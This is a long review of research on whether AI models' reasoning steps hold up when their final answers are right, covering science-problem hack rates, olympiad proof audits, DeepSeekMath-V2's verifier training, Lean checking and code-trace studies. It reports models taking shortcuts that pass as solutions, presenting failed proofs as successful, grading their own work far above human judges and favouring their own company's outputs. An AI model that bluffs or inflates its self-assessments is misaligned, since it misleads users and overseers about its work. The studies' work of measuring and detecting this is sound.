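Experts with PhDs in the relevant field labelled 300 solutions by GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, one expert per solution, and called 35% of the solutions hacks. This is not an estimate of how common hacking is, because the researchers deliberately included many suspicious solutions. The researchers used the labels to tune a panel of the same three models, which voted on solutions without seeing the reference answer and never judged their own.

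The panel found hacks in 2.2% of solutions to easy textbook problems, 28.3% of solutions to problems at the level of science olympiads and other contests, and 37.4% of solutions to HLE problems. These are percentages of all solutions, including those with wrong answers, even though a solution must have a right answer to meet the definition of a hack. Among right answers to contest-level and HLE problems, the share of hacks ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1, a much older and weaker model. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were both at about 21%.

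On the labelled solutions, the panel missed 39% of the hacks the experts had identified and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean solutions. Ren and colleagues treat their rates as lower bounds because misses outnumbered false alarms. In support of this, adjusting an earlier single-judge version for how they had drawn the sample raised its estimate for mathematics from 31% to about 37%, counting right and wrong answers together. But individual flags are not very reliable, because the experts considered about a third of the solutions flagged by the panel clean.

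The definition is also questionable, as one of the paper's examples shows. A model has to find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number N. It takes the sixth root of N, about 200,162, tests the odd numbers between 200,130 and 200,200, and multiplies runs of primes until one gives N. Ren and colleagues call this a hack because the model searches instead of following the intended derivation, and verifies only that the candidate matches the product.

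However, the problem requires only that the product match N. Prime factorization is unique, so if six consecutive primes multiply to N, no other six can. The sixth root of N must also lie between the smallest and largest of these primes, so the model can start its search there. Ren and colleagues allow candidate testing where it is an accepted method and the check is conclusive. The check is conclusive here, but whether the method is acceptable depends on what the problem's author wanted to test. If the primality tests and the multiplication are correct, the solution is valid.

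Another of their examples is more convincing. A model asked to identify a thallium salt recalled thallium sulfate and correctly checked that thallium makes up 81% of its mass. But it did not rule out the other candidates, because it never calculated the figure for the carbonate (87%) or the nitrate (77%).

The doubt about searches affects only some of the results, because numerical search and enumeration made up 16% of the hacks in mathematics and even less in physics and chemistry. The largest group in mathematics (44%) and physics (66%) was formula guessing, where a model states or assumes a formula it was supposed to derive. If the formula is true, the solution may have a gap but no false step.

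Ren and colleagues also told models not to take shortcuts. Their strictest prompt required the model to name its method in advance and to mark each key step as derived or guessed. It could decline to answer if it had no rigorous solution. On 1,008 attempts by the three models at contest and HLE problems, the results changed as follows:

| | Standard prompt | Strictest prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 41.5% | 33.3% |
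| Right answers without a hack | 34.7% | 31.3% |
| Hacks, whether the answer was right or wrong | 22.3% | 6.9% |
| Declined to answer | 0% | 22.5% |

Of the 8.2 points lost, 4.8 were right answers that the panel had counted as hacks, and 3.4 were right answers without a hack. The models mostly declined to answer rather than replace the lost shortcuts with derivations, which suggests that on these problems they could sometimes find an answer that they could not derive. On contest mathematics, where the models could solve more of the problems, a different version of the prompt raised the share of right answers without a hack from 51.9% to 56.2%.

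### Audits of competition mathematics in 2025

Results were much worse in earlier audits. For *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 146 competition problems with definite answers and had DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B write solutions. Mathematics graduate students with competition experience checked each solution in three rounds of review, with the official solution available. They accepted a solution only if every step followed from the problem and the earlier steps, so they rejected any solution with a logical gap or an unjustified conclusion.

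The models got 117 answers right, and the reviewers judged the reasoning sound in 58 of them (49.6%). The rate was 57.7% on problems from an online collection of high school olympiads and 53.8% on problems from the preliminary round of the China Mathematical Olympiad. None of the 13 right answers to International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems had sound reasoning. Across all the flawed solutions in the collection, which also included proofs, the most common faults were logical fallacies (60%) and guessing (34%).

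*Brains vs. Bytes* (Mahdavi, Daliri and colleagues, 2025) tested o1, o1-mini, o3-mini, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.0 on 455 harder problems from IMO shortlists, the pools from which the IMO's problems are chosen. Seven evaluators marked the solutions. Each was a former national olympiad medallist or had, or was working towards, a relevant PhD. A solution counted as correct only if it addressed every part of the problem without a significant error.

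| Model | Right final answers | Fully correct solutions among them |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 63.2% | 0% |
| o3-mini | 48.3% | 14.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 43.8% | 0% |
| o1-mini | 35.0% | 0% |
| o1 | 30.8% | 12.5% |

These percentages cover only the problems that have a final answer, and they are probably based on small samples. For example, o1's results are consistent with 8 right answers out of 26, one of them with a fully correct solution.

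On problems like these, the final answer can be much easier to find than the argument for it. One example in the paper asks for all functions f that satisfy

f(x² − y²) = x f(x) − y f(y)

for all real x and y. Trying simple forms soon leads to f(x) = kx, which works because both sides become k(x² − y²). The difficult part is showing that no other function works. A model that skips this part can still give the right answer, and everything it has written may be true. Mahdavi and colleagues found that generalising from a few examples and solving by trial and error were more common on problems with a final answer than on those without one. In *Challenging the Boundaries of Reasoning* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2025), another collection of olympiad problems, case studies also show models guessing answers without a rigorous proof.

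The same models were poor at judging solutions. In the test by Mahdavi and colleagues, o1 accepted 31% of correct solutions and 39% of incorrect ones. When asked to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to the same problem, the models picked the correct one between 46% and 57% of the time.

Guo and colleagues got better results with o1 and o3-mini as judges. Over the whole collection, including proofs, o1 had an F1 score of 75% and o3-mini 81%. The F1 score combines the share of flawed solutions that a judge finds with the share of its flags that are right. For comparison, a judge that flagged all 146 solutions to the answer-finding problems would score about 75% on them, because 60% of those solutions were flawed.

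### The raw traces of o3-mini

All these audits of OpenAI's models used visible solutions, since the company hides the raw traces. It made an exception for the research organisation Epoch AI. *Beyond benchmark scores* (Ho, Denain and Glazer, 2025) reports that OpenAI shared 29 raw traces of o3-mini-high (o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting) working on problems from FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark. Fourteen mathematicians read the traces.

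Thirteen of the traces ended in a right answer. The mathematicians rated each of these for its degree of "cheesing", Ho and colleagues' term for avoiding the intended reasoning. More than half showed none, but a substantial minority showed some. In one of these, o3-mini-high, which one mathematician called a "vibes-based inductive reasoner", found a correct conjecture by informal reasoning and used it to get the right answer without trying to prove it.

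About 75% of the 29 traces (about 22) contained hallucinations, often misremembered terms or formulas. Only 16 traces ended in a wrong answer, so at least about 6 of the 13 with right answers must also have contained hallucinations. The survey does not establish whether the answers depended on the hallucinations. The 29 traces may also not be typical, because OpenAI ran the tests itself and did not share all of the traces.

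### Why the rates differ

| Audit | Problems | What counted as a fault | Share of right answers with a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gull and colleagues | Engineering | Wrong displayed arithmetic | 0.6% to 23% |
| Yeadon and colleagues | HLE physics | Any false claim, even if repaired | 16% |
| Ren and colleagues | Contests and HLE | Shortcut in place of a derivation | 8% to 44% |
| Guo and colleagues | Competition mathematics | Any error or logical gap | 50% |
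| Mahdavi and colleagues | IMO shortlists | Significant error or missing part | 86% to 100% |

Part of the spread comes from problem difficulty. Ren and colleagues found higher hack rates on HLE than on textbook problems, and Guo and colleagues found their worst results on IMO problems. Harder problems usually need longer solutions, which give a model more chances to make an error. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), where humans labeled the steps of solutions to open-ended mathematics problems, Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right but got every step right in only 4 of its 72 solutions.

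How easy an answer is to guess also affects the hack rate, which was 16% on PHYBench, a set of difficult physics problems, and 42% on the mathematics questions in HLE. Ren and colleagues suggest that a whole number is easier to search for than a formula. This may explain much of the gap between their results and those of Yeadon and colleagues, who studied only physics. For GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, just 5.2% of right answers in physics were hacks.

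The two audits of competition mathematics tested some of the first reasoning models, so their rates should not be applied to current ones. On a fixed set of problems, Ren and colleagues found that the hacking rate fell from 49.5% to 37.0% between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, and from 20.7% to 13.4% between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the Claude Opus series, however, the rate fell from 50.3% in version 4.5 to 20.4% in version 4.7, then rose to 35.2% in version 4.8.

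The verdict on a solution can depend on how a fault is defined. The conjecture that o3-mini-high left unproved was true, so Yeadon and colleagues would find no error in that step. Guo and colleagues would fail the solution because the proof is missing, and Ren and colleagues would probably call it a hack. The verdicts can reverse when a model makes a false claim and later repairs it. Yeadon and colleagues would count the claim as an error, but Ren and colleagues would not necessarily call it a hack.

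An unreliable judge can affect the measured rate of wrong steps as much as the definition of a wrong step does. Ren and colleagues ran an automatic step checker on 117 right answers that they considered free of hacks, and it flagged 53% of them for local slips. That is more than three times the rate Yeadon and colleagues found using physicists and adjudication, although the problems were different.

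The reference answers may also be wrong. Yeadon and colleagues found faulty reference answers for 16 of the 99 HLE questions they reviewed closely, and corrected those they kept. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), experts reviewed six physics benchmarks. After they removed flawed questions and fixed the grading, GPT-5.6-Sol's score on the physics part of HLE rose from 47% to 79%. In one case from PHYBench, the grader gave no credit for P/(3√6), although it equals the reference answer, √6P/18. An audit that relies on such labels leaves out some sound solutions with right answers, and can count a flawed solution as right because its final answer matches a faulty reference.

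Finally, the rate depends on whether an audit checks the raw trace or the visible solution. A solution can omit false starts from the trace, but a model can also make a new mistake while writing up a correct calculation. Gull and colleagues checked only the visible responses. If a model used exact values in its trace and then misprinted one in the solution, their program would flag a wrong step that the model did not use to find the answer.

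## Proofs, where the steps are what is graded

A proof task states the conclusion in advance. Every attempt to prove that the sum of two odd numbers is even ends with the same line, so a grader has to check the steps before it and accept the proof only if they are valid.

The raw trace is a different matter. A model might start on this problem by trying 3 + 5 = 8 and 7 + 9 = 16, write that odd numbers have the form 2k, notice the mistake, and then submit:

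(2a + 1) + (2b + 1) = 2(a + b + 1)

This proof is valid even though the trace contains a false statement. Proof grading therefore tests whether a model can produce a valid proof, but not whether the model needed valid steps to find it.

### The 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad

The best-known early test of this kind is *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025). In March 2025, the researchers gave reasoning models the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) within hours of their release, and they added newer models later. Each model tried every problem four times. The researchers removed the reasoning traces and gave the visible solutions to four judges, who had all been on a national IMO team or reached the final stage of selection for one. Two judges marked each solution out of 7, with partial credit for real progress, so the maximum score for the six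 problems was 42.

| Model | Average score out of 42 | Share of points |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 12.6 | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 25% |
| o3 | 9.1 | 22% |
| o4-mini | 8.0 | 19% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (original) | 2.0 | 5% |
| o1-pro | 1.2 | 3% |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 2% |

Four other models scored between 1.2 and 2.0. The seven weakest models produced 168 solutions between them, and only one, by Grok 3, earned full marks.

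These scores are far below the same models' results on answer-only contests. OpenAI reported 99.5% for o4-mini on the 2025 AIME, for example. But the USAMO is also much harder than the AIME, which students take to qualify for it, so part of the drop would remain even if the judges had looked only for the right idea. At least one model could write a correct proof, since the May version of DeepSeek-R1 averaged 7.0 out of 7 on Problem 1. The four best models earned nearly all of their points on Problems 1 and 4, the two easiest.

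The judges also recorded the first faulty or inadequately explained step in each failed solution. The most common problem was faulty logic, including unjustified leaps. o3-mini often labeled a step "trivial" when the whole proof depended on it. Other solutions rested on unproved assumptions or followed a hopeless strategy, often the same one in all four attempts. Critical mistakes in algebra and arithmetic were uncommon, except in the original DeepSeek-R1. The models were reliable at small mechanical steps but failed at the few steps that the proof depended on, which is roughly the opposite of what the compounding formula might suggest.

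Petrov and colleagues attribute some of the faults to training on final answers. Models checked a pattern in small cases and then asserted it in general, which is often enough to find a number but is not a proof. Many also boxed a final answer, as they had been trained to do, even when the problem had none. On Problem 5, which asks for all values of *k* with a certain property, QwQ correctly worked out that every even number qualifies but then boxed only the number 2. Training on final answers is a plausible explanation, but the study did not train any models to test it.

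Human contestants usually know when they have failed to solve a problem. The models almost always presented their attempts as successful, except for two in which o3 wrote that it had no rigorous solution. Using models as graders did not help much, even when they were given a marking scheme and a verified solution. o3-mini gave its own solutions an average of 19.5 points, while the human judges gave them an average of 0.9. o4-mini was closer to the judges overall but favoured solutions by OpenAI's models.

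### Progress since then

In July 2025, o3 still produced no completely correct solution when the website MathArena tested it on that year's IMO problems, and neither did Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4, o4-mini or DeepSeek R1, according to Today Headline's *Mathematicians Question AI Performance at International Math Olympiad*. The same month, an unreleased OpenAI model scored 35 out of 42 on those problems, a gold-medal result that the company mentions in its *first proof submissions*. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough might also mean AI is getting better* reports that on the hardest of the six problems the model gave "no answer" instead of a false proof, which few of the models in the USAMO test had ever done.

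In February 2026, First Proof set ten research-level questions that were unlikely to have been in any training data. *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) reports that AI models solved more than half of them within a week. People helped to varying degrees. *OpenAI model revises proof claim* (Digital Watch) reports that OpenAI judged at least five of its own ten attempts to be probably correct, but experts found a mistake in another that it had been confident about. By November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of Claude. The low scores of March 2025 came from models trained mostly on problems with short answers and are now out of date.

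### Training a model to find faults in its own proofs

DeepSeek published its method for getting from one kind of model to the other. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) object to rewarding final answers because flawed reasoning can earn the reward and because theorem-proving problems may have no final answer. They add that models trained on answers often accept invalid proofs with obvious flaws, which makes their judgments a poor basis for training a model to write proofs.

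They therefore began with a verifier, a model that reads a problem and a proof, lists the faults and gives a score. A score of 1 means complete and rigorous, 0.5 means sound overall with minor errors or omissions, and 0 means fatally flawed. The problems came from a set of 17,503 that the researchers had collected from an online archive of contests. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote proofs, and experts scored a sample of them. The verifier then earned more reward the closer its score *s′* came to the expert's score *s*:

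R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

This reward has the same weakness as rewarding final answers. A verifier could correctly give a bad proof 0, invent the faults it lists as reasons, and still receive the full reward. So the researchers trained a second model, the meta-verifier, on experts' ratings of the verifier's reports. It checks whether the listed faults exist and whether they justify the score. When the researchers multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, the average quality of the reports, as rated by the meta-verifier itself, rose from 0.85 to 0.96. Although the reports improved, the verifier's scores on the held-out proofs were only as accurate as before.

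The third model, the generator, writes the proofs. When Shao and colleagues asked it to write a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to declare the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. They changed its task so that it had to write a proof followed by its own fault report and score, and rewarded both parts:

R = 0.76 × R_proof + 0.24 × R_report

R_proof is the verifier's score for the proof. R_report depends on how close the generator's own score comes to the verifier's and on the meta-verifier's rating of the report. (Output in the wrong format earns nothing.) With a well-argued report, the rewards come out as follows:

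| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 at most |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

Admitting a failure pays better than bluffing, and finding the fault and repairing it before submitting pays best.

As the generator improved, the faults in its proofs became harder to spot, and the verifier needed new training examples. The researchers produced these by running the verifier many times on each new proof, with each run producing a report. If enough reports gave the same lowest score and the meta-verifier confirmed their findings, the proof received that score. If no report contained a confirmed fault, the proof received a 1. The researchers sent doubtful cases to experts or discarded them. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely.

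For the hardest contest problems, the finished model wrote 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times. It then rewrote the best of them to address the faults it found, for up to 16 rounds or until one proof passed all 64 checks. Human experts graded the results. The model fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO. On the 2024 Putnam, a contest for American and Canadian undergraduates, it solved 11 of 12 problems and scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. Both contests took place before the model's release, so related material could have been in its training data. When the model did not fully solve a problem, it could usually identify the real faults in its own proof.

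Shao and colleagues compare DeepSeekMath-V2 with other companies' models, but not with an otherwise identical model trained only on final answers, so the results do not show how much the proof reward contributed. The reward depends only on the proof and the report on it, so false statements in the raw trace do not lower the reward if they are left out of the proof.

### Proofs in a minimal formal language

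Both human judges and trained verifiers can miss a bad step. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) avoid this by asking models for proofs that a simple program can check. Their benchmark, ProofGrid, has 15 tasks in elementary logic and equations, with notation simple enough to explain in a short prompt. The problems have no subject matter, so a model cannot recall a known theorem instead of reasoning. The checker ignores minor notation errors and reports the first substantive error.

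The gap between answers and proofs depends heavily on the model. On MATH 500, a widely used set of problems with short answers, three models are nearly level, but on one of ProofGrid's simpler proof-writing tasks they are far apart:

| Model | MATH 500 | ProofGrid, simple propositional proofs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 87.6% | 35% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 91.5% | 49% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91% | 94% |

The gap has disappeared for Gemini 2.5 Pro on this task. This result may not generalise, because the two tests use different problems and the proofs are among the easier ones. On a harder proof-writing task, o3 scored 22% and o4-mini 6%, despite their near-perfect AIME results. None of the 24 models came close to solving the hardest tasks.

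Arkoudas and Batzoglou also found that models often had a good plan for a proof but carried it out badly. In many cases, models, including top ones, wrote an invalid inference in the middle of a proof but rejected the same inference when shown it separately. This resembles the behaviour of DeepSeek's generator before its rewards changed, and it suggests that some wrong steps occur because the model fails to apply its knowledge while writing, rather than because it lacks that knowledge.

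### How Lean checks a proof

ProofGrid's language is too small for most mathematics. Researchers usually use Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. Taylor (2026) explains in *Lean for the working mathematician* that Lean's main attraction is Mathlib, a large library of mathematics already verified in Lean, which new proofs can build on. Lean's kernel, a small part of the program, checks the finished proof against basic logical axioms and rejects it if there is a gap.

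Take the claim that the square of an odd number is odd. A number is odd if it equals 2m + 1 for some whole number m.

1. The proof assumes that n is odd, so n = 2k + 1 for some k. Lean now requires an m for which n² = 2m + 1.
2. The author supplies m = 2k² + 2k.
3. Lean requires a proof that (2k + 1)² = 2(2k² + 2k) + 1. Both sides expand to 4k² + 4k + 1, and a routine for algebra can supply the details.

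Suppose the author had written m = 2k² + k at step 2. The remaining claim would be 4k² + 4k + 1 = 4k² + 2k + 1, which is false for every k except 0, so the kernel would reject any attempted proof of it. o3-mini often called steps trivial, but doing so here would not change the result. The kernel can also reject an otherwise valid proof over a minor slip, which is why Petrov and colleagues preferred human judges.

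Lean has had bugs, including in its kernel, the logical core that checks proofs. Programmers have written the kernel in several languages so that one version can check another, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. Some proofs can practically be checked only by machine. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is about 17 million lines of Lean, and the organisation that develops the language ran the check the day after the announcement.

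What Lean cannot check is whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for mathematicians, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem as an example:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

The formal statement looks right, but Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample. Lean still accepts the statement as well-formed, although it is false and can't be proved. An expert can spot this mistake in two lines of code, but for the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, the statement alone relies on more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib.

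A formal check can also confirm a result without confirming its written proof. When OpenAI released its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, it supplied both a paper and Lean code. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found different proofs in the two. Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem. But because the proofs differ, the Lean check covers only the steps in the code, and a reader who knows the result is right still has to check the steps in the paper.

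### 722 manuscripts and one sign error

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with full or partial solutions to 372 mathematical problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of them within a day. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt each, according to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI*. About 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code, but none of the three withdrawn ones did.

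OpenAI withdrew three mathematics manuscripts because of a sign error, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). The error invalidated a central argument in one manuscript, and the other two used a construction that depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts to repair proofs, correct statements or clarify assumptions. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit at OpenAI with finding the faults, whereas Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

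In the physics audit by Yeadon and colleagues, a sign error occurred twice and cancelled out, leaving the right answer. In a proof, the author has to correct a false line even if the error later cancels. The error in the construction that the two dependent manuscripts borrowed did not cancel, so OpenAI would have had to withdraw both even if every step they built on it had been valid.

A theorem can be true even if its proof is wrong, so the withdrawn claims may still be true. OpenAI could repair the proofs in some of the 14 revised manuscripts. A wrong step can lead to anything from a small correction to the loss of the whole result, depending on how much of the argument relies on that step and whether there is another way to prove the result. Infobae reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable but thinks some errors may be serious.

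The 0.4% withdrawal rate (three of 722) reflects only problems found in one day, in a collection that leaves out thousands of unsuccessful attempts, so it doesn't estimate how often the model's proofs fail. The manuscripts without Lean code are also more likely to contain errors. Nobody had formally checked them, and some may lack Lean code because their proofs are wrong, since a faulty proof is hard to formalise.

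Even manuscripts with Lean code need checking, because the code may not state the paper's main theorem, let alone prove it. According to the Xena blog, this is true for about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with code. One manuscript claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. Someone also has to run the code. To run Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the blog's author first had to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

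The sign error was in a finished manuscript, with no later steps to correct it. OpenAI released summaries of the model's reasoning for only a few results, so outsiders cannot tell how many sign errors the model made and fixed while writing the hundreds of manuscripts that still stand.

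## Code generation and the simulation of program runs

A program consists of steps, as a proof does, but coding benchmarks usually grade only whether the program produces the expected outputs on chosen inputs.

In a coding task, the reasoning before the code, the code itself and the test results can each be right or wrong. Suppose a model has to write a function that returns the largest number in a list. It reasons that it can start from 0, because every number in the list will be larger, and writes:

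```
def largest(numbers):
    best = 0
    for n in numbers:
        if n > best:
            best = n
    return best
```

The function passes both tests, returning 9 for [3, 9, 4] and 7 for [7]. But for [−5, −2] it returns 0, which is not in the list.

The model might also have generated the same wrong idea, followed by the familiar line `best = numbers[0]`, which works for any non-empty list. Or its reasoning might have correctly started from the first number, while its code mistakenly started from 0. All of these programs pass both tests. Adding [−5, −2] as a third test would expose the faulty programs, but not the faulty reasoning behind the working one.

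### What a passed test establishes

Tests check a program's outcomes, and only for the inputs they include. HumanEval+ extends HumanEval, a widely used set of short Python problems, by adding more tests for each problem. Even a patch that passes thorough tests can duplicate existing code or be so hard to read that the project's maintainers would reject it.

Tests can also pass a broken program or fail a sound one. Huang, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Does More Thinking Pay Off?*, found both problems while preparing BugsInPy, a collection of 501 real bugs from open-source Python projects. They set aside 17 unsuitable bugs and checked the rest by running the projects' tests. In four cases, the buggy program passed the tests that should have exposed the bug, and in 68 cases the official repair failed, although the rebuilt software environment may have caused some of these failures. In MBPP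 Pro, a set of function-writing problems, 4 of the 378 reference solutions failed their own tests. The researchers excluded all these cases, but a benchmark that kept them would misgrade some programs.

### Good plans and failing code

In *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs*, Xue, Uddin and Wang (2025) compared the quality of models' reasoning steps with the test results for their code. They gave six reasoning models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, 100 tasks from BigCodeBench, a benchmark of practical Python problems that use many software libraries. Fourteen of the tasks came from its hard set. Because raw traces are long and hard to read, the researchers asked each model to write its reasoning as numbered steps. The lists averaged about six steps, so they are closer to plans than to raw traces.

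Twenty-one graduate students with computer science backgrounds rated the lists, with three raters for each task:

| Criterion | What the raters counted | Lists with a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Requirements that the steps address | 44.5% |
| Efficiency | Steps that advance the solution | 33.5% |
| Logical consistency | Steps that follow from earlier ones | 7.5% |

The most common fault was failing to plan for edge cases, such as empty or malformed input. Other lists of steps missed an explicit requirement. One task was to double every number in some data, including digits inside longer text, but the model's steps covered only text that was entirely numeric.

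Logical faults were rare, but the programs often failed. o3-mini averaged about 0.98 out of 1 for both consistency and completeness, yet its code passed the tests on only 56% of the standard tasks and 36% of the hard ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged about 0.96 on both criteria, and its code passed on 29% of the standard tasks and 21% of the hard ones. Of the three criteria, completeness was the best predictor of failure, but its correlation with failure was weak, at −0.22 on hard tasks and −0.10 on standard ones.

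In a small follow-up, Xue and colleagues took 26 tasks that o3-mini had failed with faulty steps and had it rewrite the steps, once with hints about the faults and once without. Human raters gave the steps written with hints a perfect 1.00 for consistency and 0.99 for completeness, but the resulting code solved only one of the 26 tasks, the same number as without hints.

Errors in reasoning may still be harmful. A six-step plan leaves most of a program's details open, so the program may go wrong in details the plan doesn't cover. Raters also penalized faults that could not have affected the program. They marked one list down for choosing names for two output files before encrypting a key, although the order makes no difference to the result. Penalizing such faults would weaken any correlation between ratings and test results.

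### Whether a longer trace improves the code

Huang and colleagues tested more directly whether traces are useful. They used Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba whose reasoning can be turned on or off, to compare the same model with and without a trace. They ran every task five times in each mode.

| Benchmark | Solved without a trace | Solved with a trace | Median trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval Pro (writing functions) | 71.1% | 76.5% | 3,318 tokens |
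| MBPP Pro (writing functions) | 68.1% | 69.5% | 2,221 tokens |
| BugsInPy (fixing bugs) | 3.5% | 7.9% | 3,469 tokens |

The gain on MBPP Pro is small enough to be due to chance. On BugsInPy, the share of bugs fixed more than doubled, but the model still failed to fix more than 90% of them.

The researchers conclude that models often generate more reasoning than the solution needs. When asked for a function that finds the two closest numbers in a list, one model wrote 7,430 tokens of reasoning and then 12 lines of code. To test how much of the reasoning was needed, the researchers cut stored traces short and had Qwen3-32B, with its own reasoning switched off, write a program from what was left. Keeping only the first half of each trace caused no statistically significant drop in performance for any of the four models whose traces they used.

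The figures leave room for doubt. On the two function-writing benchmarks, halving the trace lowered the pass rate in seven of eight comparisons, by 1.4 points on average across all eight. The study corrected for 180 statistical tests, which makes an effect of this size easy to miss. For Qwen3-32B's own traces on HumanEval Pro, the pass rate rose with every additional quarter:

| Share of the trace kept | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
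|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 71.1% | 72.0% | 74.2% | 76.2% | 76.8% |

The 0% figure comes from the separate comparison above, so it is not perfectly comparable with the others. Even so, half of the trace seems to have provided only about half of the benefit, so the later reasoning was probably useful.

Reasoning helps much more on harder problems. In *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) found that reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's pass rate by 25 points on LiveCodeBench and 30 points on CodeContests, two sets of competitive programming problems. Prompting the model to keep its reasoning brief lowered its average pass rate across six benchmark settings by 17 to 19 points.

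### Traces that never reach the code

A model can also fail because its trace is too long, even if every statement in it is true. Twist and colleagues gave seven open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, a limit of about 32,000 tokens for reasoning and code together. Some models reached the limit while still reasoning and never produced a program, a failure the researchers call reasoning-trace overflow.

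Overflow was generally rare on simple functions, although OpenReason-7B ran out of tokens on 27.7% of them. For several combinations of model and benchmark, more than half of all attempts overflowed. Of these traces, 94% had become stuck in a loop, repeating the same passage at least three times over 2,000 characters or more. But 99% of the traces that exceeded 16,000 tokens and still led to an answer contained no loop.

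The simplest remedy is to end the trace after a set number of tokens and make the model write its code from the reasoning it has produced so far. The best limit raised the average pass rate of CodeReason-7B, a programming model, by almost 20 points. OpenReason-7B did best with no trace. Larger models may need such limits less, since overflow fell sharply with model size within the Qwen family.

Neither study marked the statements in the traces as true or false. Huang and colleagues labelled 3,943 segments by purpose, and found that traces for writing functions mostly planned and checked a solution, while traces for fixing bugs mostly located the fault. But a segment labelled "verification" could contain a mistaken check. The comparisons show that a trace can help or hinder code writing, but not whether the trace has to be valid.

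### Comparing a trace with the real run

When a model predicts what a program will output, researchers can check its individual steps. A computer can record the value of every variable as the program runs, so a claim such as "best is now 9" can be checked against that record without an expert or LLM judge.

In *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces*, Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues (2025) tested o4-mini, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 on 427 programs with 12 inputs each. The inputs included ordinary values, edge cases and invalid data. The models had to write out how they arrived at each output. Their accuracy ranged from 85% to 98%, depending on the model, the type of input and the source of the programs.

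For each wrong output, the researchers located the first program statement at which the trace departed from the real run. They also classified what had gone wrong in the trace as a whole. Their counts for ordinary and edge-case inputs add up to 1,400 failures:

| Type of error | Example | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | Evaluating 2 + 3 + 1 + 4/2 as 9 | 48% |
| Indexing | Running through a loop that never starts | 9% |
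| Misreported output | Reaching "aaayyyaba" but reporting "aaayyyaab" | 8% |
| Skipped statements | Leaving out updates inside a loop | 8% |
| Missing verification | Treating 2,639 as prime, although it is 7 × 13 × 29 | 7% |
| Misread input | Getting the length of the input wrong | 7% |
| Control flow | Judging that two different characters are equal | 6% |
| Misjudged built-in function | Giving the wrong result for a standard hash function | 4% |
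| Hallucination | Reporting a runtime error that would not occur | 2% |

About half of the traces first went wrong at a basic statement, such as an assignment or a sum. In olympiad proofs, by contrast, most reasoning models had little trouble with arithmetic and failed at the few steps that needed an idea. Simulating a program requires many small operations but no new ideas, and a single wrong value can carry through to the end.

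The misreported outputs are real cases of version B of the rolls problem, with correct steps and a miscopied result.

The researchers also repaired some of the computation errors by keeping the trace up to the mistake, supplying the correct value and letting the model continue. This fixed 258 of 439 wrong outputs, or about 59%. The result supports the view that wrong values cause wrong outputs, although some attempts might have succeeded on a second try without any help. In the other cases, the model did not use the supplied value, made a new mistake or had other faults in its reasoning.

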